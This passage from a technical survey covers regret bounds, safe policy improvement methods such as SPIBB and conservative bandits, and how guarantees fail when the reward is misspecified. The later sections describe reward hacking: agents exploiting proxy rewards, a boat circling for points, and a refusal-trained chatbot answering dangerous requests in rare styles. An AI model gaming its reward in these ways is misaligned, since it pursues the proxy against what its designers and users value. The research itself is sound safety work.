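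With 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, that rate previously applied only after roughly 10⁶² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the requirement to span² · S³A steps, or 400,000 in this example. It also shows that not knowing the span unavoidably adds regret of order span² · SA.

Other results concern episodic problems, in which the process restarts after H steps. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) proves an expected regret of order √(H³SAK) over K episodes, for large enough K. This matches the lower bound without any logarithmic factor, which no earlier algorithm had done. The algorithm's bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, so it is not strictly optimistic and sometimes underestimates the best policy's value. The proof bounds the regret this causes.

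The regret bound need not depend on the length of the episode if the total reward per episode is at most 1 and the transition probabilities stay the same throughout. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret by √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms. The second term is 6.4 billion for 10 states and 4 actions, so the bound is informative only over a very large number of episodes.

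*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case regret rate is lower when several arms are tied for best. With 100 arms, regret is of order 9.9√T if one arm is best and 0.7√T if 50 are, up to logarithmic factors. The learner needs to know roughly how many arms are tied.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these proofs assume that the reward the learner observes is the one we care about. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality applies to the mean of whatever numbers the learner receives, so if those numbers come from a proxy, every step of the UCB1 proof still holds, with m* as the best average proxy reward. Zhou and colleagues treat the reward function as known and remark in a footnote that "Learning reward is not a main obstacle in RL." That is fair statistically, since averaging out noise in a reward is comparatively easy, but it doesn't address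 whether the reward is the right one.

The proofs also need bounded losses. Jaksch and colleagues note that if rewards range from r_min to r_max instead of 0 to 1, their bounds grow by a factor of r_max − r_min. In the earlier three-action bandit, where the true rewards are 1, 2 and −100, that factor is 102. Someone also has to know the range, including how bad the worst outcome could be, before the learner has tried anything.

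Finally, the learner must be able to recover from its mistakes. In a bandit it always can, because the situation never changes, and in an episodic problem the restart lets it recover. Without restarts, the finite diameter ensures recovery. The bias span can be finite when the diameter is not, but the usual condition for this still requires all states to be reachable from one another, except those that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy.

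### What a small total leaves open

A regret bound limits only the total regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) object in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that it therefore cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In medicine, a treatment policy that causes rare grave complications could have the same regret as one that causes frequent mild side effects. A learner can also keep making severe mistakes forever while its regret grows only logarithmically, for example by taking the worst action in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the best action in all other rounds.

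"Unifying PAC and Regret" proposes a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and gives an algorithm that satisfies it. With high probability, and for every ε at once, the guarantee limits the number of episodes in which the learner falls short of the optimal policy by more than ε. It implies a high-probability regret bound, but a regret bound does not imply it.

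Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, observed that UCRL2 and related algorithms also go through ever longer runs of suboptimal play, even late in learning. These algorithms follow a doubling rule, which keeps the current policy in place until a visit count doubles. Doubling takes longer as data accumulates, so the learner keeps a bad policy for longer. A different stopping rule makes the expected loss during such a run grow logarithmically with its length instead of linearly, while leaving the overall regret bound mostly intact. The proof covers only certain classes of decision process.

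Bounds on expected regret also average over runs, and a single run can go much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the regret of UCB is of order T, as bad as not learning at all, with a probability that falls only polynomially as T grows. A few unlucky early rewards can make the best arm look poor, and the learner then plays it too rarely to find out otherwise. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that any learner that adapts well to every individual bandit must carry some of this risk. Learners that aim only for the best worst-case rate can avoid it.

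Early performance can be poor even when nothing unlucky happens. Suppose UCB1 learns from the true reward in the three-action bandit, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each action always gives its average reward. In 100,000 rounds, UCB1 plays the disastrous action c about 23 times, whereas the baseline policy plays it once on average. UCB1 still averages about 1.68 per round on the original reward scale, compared with the baseline's 1.10. For roughly the first 3,000 rounds, however, its total reward is below the baseline's. UCB1 and UCRL2 do not take the baseline policy into account, so nothing stops them from doing worse than it while they learn. Preventing this requires an explicit constraint like the one Wu and colleagues impose in *Conservative Bandits*.

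## How can a learner guarantee that it does no worse than the existing policy?

A learner that acts while it learns, like UCB1, needs a rule for when it can safely experiment, but one that works only from recorded data has a simpler safeguard because it can return the existing policy unchanged. Methods for recorded data therefore differ mainly in how they decide that a change is safe.

### Testing a candidate on held-out data

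*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy that falls below the minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the old policy's return, this is a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee with no slack.

The data are trajectories, or records of whole runs under the old policy. The algorithm puts a fifth of them in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to pick one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test that follows. It then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches the required minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise, it outputs "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

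Using separate data to choose a policy and to test it matters because a search compares many policies. A test with a 5% error rate, applied to two bad policies, can pass at least one of them up to 10% of the time. With thousands of policies, at least one bad policy would almost certainly pass by luck. Testing only the chosen policy, on data that wasn't used to choose it, keeps the error rate at δ, the level set for the test.

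The test trajectories come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. It multiplies the return of each trajectory by the importance weight

w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁) ] × [ π(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂) ] × …

which is the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the old policy. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return. In the three-action bandit, the baseline plays b about one time in ten, so an estimate for "always b" gives each record of b a weight of about 10 and every other record a weight of 0. Over several steps the weights multiply. If the candidate makes ten such choices in a row, only about one trajectory in ten billion matches it, and that one gets a weight of ten billion.

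A few huge weights can dominate the average, so the strictest version of the test caps each weighted return at a number c. The cap can only lower the estimate, which keeps the bound valid. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, n test trajectories, and a sample variance V of the capped values, the lower bound is

average capped value − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For c = 10, δ = 0.05 and 720 test trajectories, the last term alone subtracts 0.12.

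Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. With 50 trajectories, the strict test never approved a change. It approved safe improvements from 900 trajectories, or from 400 when the search for a candidate stayed closer to the old policy. A looser test based on bootstrapping (repeated resampling of the data) approved them from as few as 50, but its error rate is only approximately δ. Although the allowed error rate δ was 5%, all versions approved a policy below the minimum in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a small gridworld or a digital marketing problem built from a company's data. The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change between recording and deployment.

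### Comparing both policies under the same model

This test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so if a candidate is clearly better in well-documented states but doubtful elsewhere, it fails and the designer loses the improvement in those states. Petrik and colleagues wanted to combine the old and new policies state by state. They start from estimated transition probabilities and a limit on the error of each estimate, which together define a set of models that contains the true one.

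The obvious test takes the new policy's return under the worst model in the set and the baseline's return under the best, and requires the first to be at least as high as the second. This is too strict, because the two policies will operate in the same world. If the uncertainty is large enough, even the baseline fails when the test compares it with itself. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies under the same model ξ and look for the policy that maximises the smallest difference:

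max over π of min over ξ of [ J(π, ξ) − J(π_b, ξ) ]

Their own example has two possible models.

| Policy | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Guaranteed gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture beats the baseline by 0.5 whichever model is true. Bounding the two returns separately would rule it out, because its worst return, 1.5, is below the baseline's best return, 2. The safest improvement may have to be a randomized policy, since neither A nor B alone guarantees any gain.

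Petrik and colleagues prove that solving the joint comparison is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. An ordinary worst-case calculation can work through the states and pick the most harmful transitions in each. In the joint comparison, a harmful transition may lower the returns of both policies, and whether that widens the gap between them depends on the transitions in all the other states.

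Their practical algorithm assumes that the transitions following the baseline's own actions are known exactly. This fixes the baseline's return and makes the problem tractable. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline generated the data and always takes the same action in a given state. But if the baseline takes each action at least occasionally, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the algorithm just optimises the estimated model. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) raise this objection in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, and their own method avoids the hard optimisation.

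### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The method, SPIBB, sets a threshold N∧. If the data contain fewer than N∧ records of an action in some state, the new policy must take that action there with exactly the baseline's probability. SPIBB searches for the best policy that obeys this constraint, using a model estimated from the data. It first evaluates the current policy in the model. Then, in each state, it copies the baseline's probabilities for the rarely recorded actions and gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

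Suppose the three-action bandit has 10,000 recorded baseline actions and N∧ is 100. The data contain about 9,000 records of a, 1,000 of b, and probably none of c. SPIBB moves a's probability to b and leaves c's at 0.00001, which raises the true return from 1.099 to about 1.999. SPIBB limits c because it appears too rarely in the data, regardless of its reward.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses no more than ζ against the baseline, where

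ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. Returns omit the factor 1 − γ. The first term allows for errors in the model. If the estimated gain is larger than that term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

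The paper's gridworld, which has 25 squares and 4 moves, shows how many records this takes. The reward is 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 otherwise, so every return lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values.

| Threshold N∧ | First term of ζ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 |
| 33,000,000 | 0.10 |

The baseline earns 0.4 here and the best policy 0.6. If the estimated gain is 0.2, the theorem guarantees an improvement only with at least about 8.2 million records per state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues ran their experiments with thresholds between 5 and 100 records, where the theorem's bound on the loss is far larger than any loss a policy could incur.

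Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment on 100,000 random data sets and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe in the gridworld and nearly optimal on large data sets. Plain optimisation of the estimated model sometimes produced very poor policies even with a lot of data, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two records determined their estimated value. A variant of SPIBB that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely recorded action did even better in most tests, although it has no proven guarantee.

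SPIBB-DQN is a deep-learning version of SPIBB for problems with too many states to count. It replaces the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs scored as badly as the task allows. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The theorem requires a finite number of states and exact counts, so it doesn't cover this version.

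### A faulty proof and cheaper data

A successor, Soft-SPIBB, relaxed the rule. It lets the new policy change the probability of any action, but limits the total change in each state and counts changes to uncertain actions more heavily. Its designers presented it as provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof fails. The proof assumed a limit on how fast uncertainty grows, with the expected uncertainty at the next step less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty.

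Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state appears in the data about 1/n as often as the starting state. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, it is at least √n times as large at the next step. With only two final states, this increase violates the assumption for any γ above about 0.71. On randomly generated decision processes, too, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

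Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring that, in every state, the new policy also look at least as good as the baseline according to the returns the baseline actually collected. They then tested the repaired version on a simulated river with 25 states and 5 actions, where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline earned 29.5 and the best policy 43.1, and they set the parameters so that the guarantee allowed a loss of 8.

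With 5,000 recorded steps, the repaired method averaged 29.6 over its worst 1% of runs, practically the same as the baseline. With a million steps it reached 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper error estimate, but the guaranteed minimum was still 21.5. A third method, DUIPI, lowers the estimated value of each action according to how uncertain the estimate is. It reached 38.0 with a guaranteed minimum of 37.6, though its guarantee relies on approximations. Scholl and colleagues left the original SPIBB out of this comparison because it needed too much data. For a slack of 8 and δ = 0.05, its formula requires about 2.07 million records per state-action pair. (They give 1,832,114, which corresponds to δ = 0.95.)

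More recent work tries to reduce the amount of data required. One reason the requirement is large is the factor 2^S inside the logarithm, which makes the number of records grow in proportion to the number of states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* gives a bound with 8S²A² in its place. With ζ squared as in the original theorem, this bound lowers the requirement in Laroche and colleagues' gridworld from 33 million to about 18 million records.

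The same paper further reduces the data needed by using knowledge of how the environment works. If the chance of slipping is the same on every square of an icy grid, the learner can pool records from all the squares to estimate it. A second technique rules out an action in advance if its best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome. Each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some of the test environments, and the largest reduction came from using both in a simulated taxi task.

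Pooling has the drawback that one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. These losses were all within the permitted slack, but the slack was very large, at about 2,895 in the taxi task. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 lowered the slack from about 41 to 19.

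### Exploring with saved reward

An online learner cannot wait for millions of records, because its own actions produce them. In conservative bandits, it pays for its experiments with reward it has already saved. Wu and colleagues write their constraint on the total reward as

m(a₁) + … + m(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · m₀ for every round t

where m₀ is the average reward of the default arm and α is the fraction the learner may lose. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. Each play of the default arm adds α·m₀ to it.

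In each round, the Conservative UCB algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does. It then calculates what the budget would be after playing that arm, using a lower confidence bound for every reward it is unsure of. If that budget is at least 0, it plays the arm; otherwise it plays the default. As data accumulate, the lower bounds rise, which raises the recorded value of earlier experiments.

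The learner treats an untried arm as worth 0, the lowest average reward allowed, so it cannot try an alternative to the default before round 1/α. That is round 10 for α = 0.1 and round 1,000 for α = 0.001. As long as every alternative still has a lower bound of 0, the learner must choose the default in at least a fraction 1 − α of all rounds.

This phase can last a long time. In the bandit Wu and colleagues used for their experiments, the default arm has an average reward of 0.5, the best arm 0.6, and three others 0.4. With the simpler of their two confidence intervals and δ = 0.0001, the learner has to play the best arm about 140 times before that arm's lower bound rises above 0. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also reports that algorithms in this family often play the baseline for a very long time before they explore. An oracle version of the algorithm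 had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, so the constraint itself isn't the main cause.

The size of a 10% loss also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The theory requires average rewards between 0 and 1, so in the three-action bandit −100 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 1. The baseline's average reward is then 0.991, and a learner that may lose 10% of that can average about −9 on the original scale. Limiting the loss to 10% of the baseline's original 1.099 requires an α of about 0.0011. The learner then plays the baseline for 919 rounds before its first experiment.

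Wu and colleagues prove that, with K alternatives to the default arm and with high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

√(KTL) + KL / (α·m₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. The proof looks at the last round in which the learner had to fall back on the default. At that point the budget was nearly exhausted, so the reward saved by default plays cannot have been much more than the experiments had used up. Confidence intervals limit how much each arm can use up, and dividing the total by α·m₀ limits the number of default plays. A cruder strategy that saves first and then explores freely multiplies the whole regret by 1/(α·m₀), which is 20 in their experiment.

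No algorithm can avoid the extra regret entirely. Under mild conditions, any learner that meets the constraint has, on some bandit, an expected regret of at least the larger of √(KT)/7.2 and K/(51.5·α·m₀). For 4 alternatives, 10,000 rounds and m₀ = 0.5, the first term is 28. The second is 1.6 at a tolerance of α = 0.1, which leaves the lower bound unchanged, but 155 at α = 0.001, which makes the bound more than five times as high. The bound holds even if the learner only has to meet the constraint in the final round.

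### The same constraint in a decision process

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to processes in which actions change the state. A harmless-looking action can now lead to a state where even the baseline earns little reward, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget right away. The learner also has to commit to a policy for many steps and judge beforehand whether its budget covers them all.

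The CUCRL2 algorithm computes the same optimistic policy as UCRL2, then evaluates it under the least favourable model that fits the data. If the reward saved so far covers the possible shortfall, CUCRL2 follows the optimistic policy for the next stretch. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. Each stretch can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the algorithm can calculate the possible shortfall in advance.

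Regret is still of order √T, as for UCRL2. But the learner may follow the baseline for up to order √T steps, whereas in a bandit that number hardly grows with T. The proof also assumes that under every policy, the learner eventually gets from any state to any other, which is a stronger condition than the finite diameter that UCRL2 requires. The bound grows with the time that the slowest policy takes to do this. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary.

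In a test on a stock-keeping problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint in 100 runs of 70,000 steps. UCRL2 violated it in a substantial share of the first 15,000 steps, most often when α was small. However, UCRL2 reached low regret sooner because it could try very poor policies early on.

### What near-zero regret against one arm costs

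A 10% tolerance lets the permitted loss grow with every round. A designer might prefer a fixed limit, so that the learner's total reward never falls more than B below the default's. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, showed that holding the worst-case regret against one arm to B forces the worst-case regret against some other arm to be at least of order KT/B, where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds.

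The formula follows from a rough calculation. Suppose each of K alternatives might be worse than the default by a small amount Δ. A learner that may lose at most B in total can play the alternatives about B/Δ times, or B/(KΔ) times each. But recognising an alternative that is better by Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays. If Δ is smaller than K/B, the learner reaches its loss limit before it can recognise a better alternative. It then misses a gain of up to K/B in each of T rounds, or KT/B in total.

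| Regret allowed against the default, B | Regret against some other arm, KT/B |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 |

These figures are for K = 4 and T = 10,000 and ignore constant factors. In the last row, the regret equals the maximum possible loss over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, so there is no point in learning. The trade-off arises because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Wu and colleagues note that if the learner could see what every arm would have earned, it could keep its regret against the default constant with almost no increase in its regret against the other arms.

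Lattimore's formula also explains why the percentage constraint adds so much less regret. If a learner may lose a fraction α of the baseline's reward, then B = α·m₀·T, and KT/B becomes K/(α·m₀), the same expression as in Wu and colleagues' lower bound. The added regret does not grow with T because the permitted loss grows in proportion to T.

### How slack adds up over many updates

Deployed systems are usually updated more than once, and the losses allowed by each guarantee can add up. Suppose a company updates a policy 100 times, each time using the previous policy as the baseline and a slack of ζ = 0.01. Even if every update meets its guarantee, the final policy may be worse than the original by 1.0, which is the entire range if returns lie between 0 and 1.

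The failure probabilities also add up. If each certificate holds with probability 0.95 and the failures are independent, all 100 hold with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. On average, five fail, and nothing limits how bad a failed update can be.

In practice, successive updates often share data, so their failures may not be independent. The bound that always holds is the sum, kδ for k updates. Here that is 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The original paper by Thomas and colleagues gave the bound as 2δ for any number of updates. Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, and left open whether the better formula for independent failures also applies to their method.

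Tightening the slack takes far more data than tightening the confidence level. For all 100 certificates to hold with probability at least 0.95, each needs δ = 0.0005, which raises the data requirement of SPIBB in the gridworld by only about 18% per update. To keep the total loss to 0.01, each update needs ζ = 0.0001. The required number of records grows with 1/ζ², so each update needs 10,000 times as much data as it would with ζ = 0.01.

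An easier remedy is to compare every new policy with the original one. Thomas and colleagues do this in their experiments by keeping the minimum performance fixed, and Wu and colleagues always define their constraint relative to the same default arm. The permitted losses then no longer accumulate across updates, although the failure probabilities still do. But a fixed reference doesn't protect later gains. If the first 50 updates double the return, the next update can erase that entire gain and still pass.

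## What does each guarantee certify when the reward is wrong?

A guarantee computed from the proxy reward certifies only the proxy return, as the three-action bandit showed. To conclude anything about the true return, the designer must also know something about how the two rewards differ.

### How an error in the reward carries over

The simplest such knowledge is a limit on the size of the error. Suppose the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. (In earlier formulas ε limited the regret, whereas here it limits the error in the reward.) Return is occupancy times reward, so for any two policies π₁ and π₂ with occupancy measures μ₁ and μ₂,

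J(π₁, R) − J(π₂, R) = J(π₁, R̃) − J(π₂, R̃) − Σ (μ₁ − μ₂) · (R̃ − R)

The sum at the end is the part of the proxy difference that comes from errors. Each state-action pair contributes at most ε times the difference in how often the two policies visit it, so the sum is at most ε · Σ |μ₁ − μ₂|. Half of Σ |μ₁ − μ₂| is the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, TV(μ₁, μ₂). It is the share of time that the two policies spend differently, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. The errors can therefore change the proxy difference by at most 2ε · TV(μ₁, μ₂).

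Comparing the learned policy π with the true optimum π*, whose proxy return cannot exceed the best proxy return, gives

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2ε · TV(μ_π, μ_π*)

Comparing π with the baseline gives

true improvement ≥ proxy improvement − 2ε · TV(μ_π, μ_b)

For example, let ε be 0.05. A policy with a proxy regret of 0.02 could have a true regret of up to 0.12. If a policy spends 10% of its time differently from the baseline and has a proxy gain of 0.03, its true gain is at least 0.03 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02.

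The designer can control the distance to the baseline but not the distance to the true optimum. The true optimum depends on the true reward, which the designer failed to write down, so the safe assumption is a distance of 1. Both policies in the baseline formula are known, so the designer can estimate the distance between them and reduce it. Following the new policy in only a tenth of all runs, and the baseline in the rest, divides the distance by ten. It also divides both the possible loss from reward errors and the proxy gain by ten, so it cannot by itself turn a doubtful improvement into a certified one.

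Neither formula says anything if the error has no limit. That can happen when the proxy leaves out something people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxies. With ε infinite, any distance above 0 allows an infinite loss. A limit that is finite but huge is not much better, since an ε of one million and a distance of 0.001 allow a loss of 2,000 points. In the three-action bandit ε is 110, and the baseline formula guarantees only that "always c" loses no more than about 211 points. (It loses 101.)

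Large errors are also typical. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming a uniform limit on the error but rejected this because all their motivating examples violate it. In one, a boat-racing program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. In another, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and outputs the maximum reward.

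### A small error that leads to the worst policy

Even a small ε can be too large, because it has to be small compared with the differences between returns, which can be far smaller than the rewards themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has probability p of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

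Let M be 100 and p be 0.01. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1, which seems reasonable because reaching that state is progress. The error is 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100. Returns are long-run averages per step.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

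The best policy under the proxy is to stop halfway, which has the lowest true return of any policy and is worse than doing nothing. The goal is worth 100, but the agent can spend less than 1% of its time there, so a small bonus it can collect at every step outweighs the goal's reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version. They define a proxy as conflating reward and value if, up to scale and an added constant, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value of the state, which is the reward still to come from that state. However small the minimum degree of conflation β is, the proxy's optimal policy earns −1 once M is large enough and p is small enough.

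They also show how a learning system could acquire such a proxy. In a common method, people choose which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, and the system fits a reward function to many such choices, assuming that people judged only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where each clip leads, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons that together connect all the states. In the three-state example with p = 0.01, optimising that reward gives −1 for any M above about 1.01. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number.

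Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

### What more data does to SPIBB

A baseline guarantee can also seem to protect against a wrong reward when the protection comes from something else. SPIBB, for example, copies the baseline's probability for any action with fewer than N∧ records. Laroche and colleagues estimate rewards from the same records as transitions, so if the records contain proxy rewards, SPIBB optimises the proxy.

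Take the three-action bandit again, with N∧ = 50. The baseline plays the exploit c once in 100,000 rounds.

| Recorded actions | Expected records of c | Resulting policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | b, with c at its baseline probability | 2.000 | 1.999 |
| 5 million | 50 | one of the other two, at roughly even odds | 2.000 or 10 | 1.999 or −100 |
| 10 million | 100 | always c | 10 | −100 |

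With a million records, c falls below the threshold and keeps its probability of 0.00001. The proxy's error about c therefore cancels out of the comparison with the baseline, and the true gain equals the proxy gain of 0.9. The new policy is still far from the baseline (a distance of 0.9) because it replaces a with b. The uniform formula doesn't account for where the error is, so it would allow a loss of about 197 points here.

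With ten million records, c passes the threshold. There is now good evidence that c earns a proxy reward of 10, so SPIBB plays only c. The scarcity of data about c had protected the designer, and collecting more data removed that protection.

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee for "always c" than for the harmless policy, because the estimated gain is larger. For this bandit, with δ = 0.05 and returns of at most 10 in absolute value, the slack ζ is about 9.8 for "always c" and about 17.8 for the harmless policy. With a threshold of 250 and 50 million records, the slack for "always c" becomes negative, and the theorem correctly certifies that the policy improves on the baseline's proxy return by at least 0.5.

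When actions change the state, SPIBB does not fully limit how often the new policy takes rare actions. It keeps the probability of a rare action in a given state at the baseline's level, but the new policy may visit that state more often. If it visits the state ten times as often as the baseline does, it also takes the rare action there ten times as often.

### Good behaviour from wrong labels

In some experiments, scarce data have protected learners from rewards that were completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data, using five algorithms and dozens of data sets from simulated robots. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negative of the true reward. On many data sets these agents did better than the policy that had collected the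 data, and in a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data.

For example, in a small grid world, the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learning algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it assigns low value to anything the data do not cover. The data do not cover what would happen after a run ends early, so the algorithm avoids such runs and goes to the key, where it can stay within the data longest. It learned this policy with all three wrong rewards, whereas plain imitation of the recorded actions failed.

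Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the given reward while never leaving the region covered by the data. Their Theorem 1 bounds the algorithm's regret under the true reward, even though the algorithm never receives that reward. The theorem assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy under the true reward would do. It also assumes that the data have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and nearly maximises the wrong reward is also close to optimal under the true one.

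The guarantee depends mostly on that last assumption, which is a claim about the true reward and so is hard to check for a designer who cannot specify that reward. It is plausible when the data come from experts, or when someone stopped every run that went wrong. The experiments also include cases without it. In a running task where every recorded run lasted exactly 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy in the data. On one data set that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance fell as the reward got further from the true one. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse on data from many different policies, because only some of the many ways to stay within the data were good.

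For the hopping task and a similar walking task, Li and colleagues removed terminal transitions, such as falls, from the data before training on wrong rewards. A designer can deliberately exclude unsafe states in the same way. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy also visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every recorded step that violated a safety limit. Ordinary algorithms then performed about as well as specialised ones, except on one group of tasks where the specialised ones also struggled. They describe these results as preliminary, and the method requires someone to label the unsafe steps.

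In the three-action bandit, about 100 of the ten million records use c. Playing c therefore stays within the data, and there is no later state in which the learner could fail to survive, so only deleting those records would help.

### Low error on the data, high regret

A designer who learns a reward model from examples usually knows its average error on those examples, but the transfer formulas need its largest error. The largest error can be as big as the average error divided by the probability of the rarest state-action pair. In the bandit, the proxy's average error on the baseline's actions is 0.0011 points. Dividing by 0.00001, the probability of the rarest action, gives 110, which is exactly the proxy's error about c.

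In a summary of a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for low error in training followed by high regret. They measure error as a share of the range of rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst). A data distribution D is safe, for a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε under D leads to a policy that is optimal for that model and has regret below L.

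If D gives every state-action pair some positive probability, then D is safe for a small enough ε. It is enough that

ε < (1/√2) · (range of returns / range of rewards) · (smallest probability in D) · L

with returns on the scale of J. This condition is tight up to a factor of √2. For the bandit, the two ranges are equal and the smallest probability is 0.00001. To keep regret below 1% of the range, or 1.02 points, the average error has to be below about 0.0000072 points. The proxy's average error is about 150 times that. In a system with billions of possible states, the smallest probability is far lower, and no realistic amount of training would reach the required accuracy.

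For a fixed ε, D is unsafe if even one policy has regret of at least L and D puts a total probability of less than ε on the state-action pairs it visits. A reward model can then overrate those actions with almost no effect on its average error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests, which could answer them in a style that hardly ever occurs in the training data, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, no distribution is safe. With ε = 0.01 and 100 such styles, D must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less.

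One of their results is a baseline guarantee for a learner that maximises the learned reward minus a penalty that is smallest at a reference policy. If D covers everything, and the reference policy is not already the best choice under the penalised true reward, then for small enough ε the learned policy has a higher true return than the reference. This is because, with a perfect reward model, the learner would accept a larger penalty only for a higher return, and a nearly perfect model leads to nearly the same policy. The required ε may again be too small to achieve, and for a fixed ε the penalty does not rule out a mismatch if D gives too little probability to the worst policy's actions.

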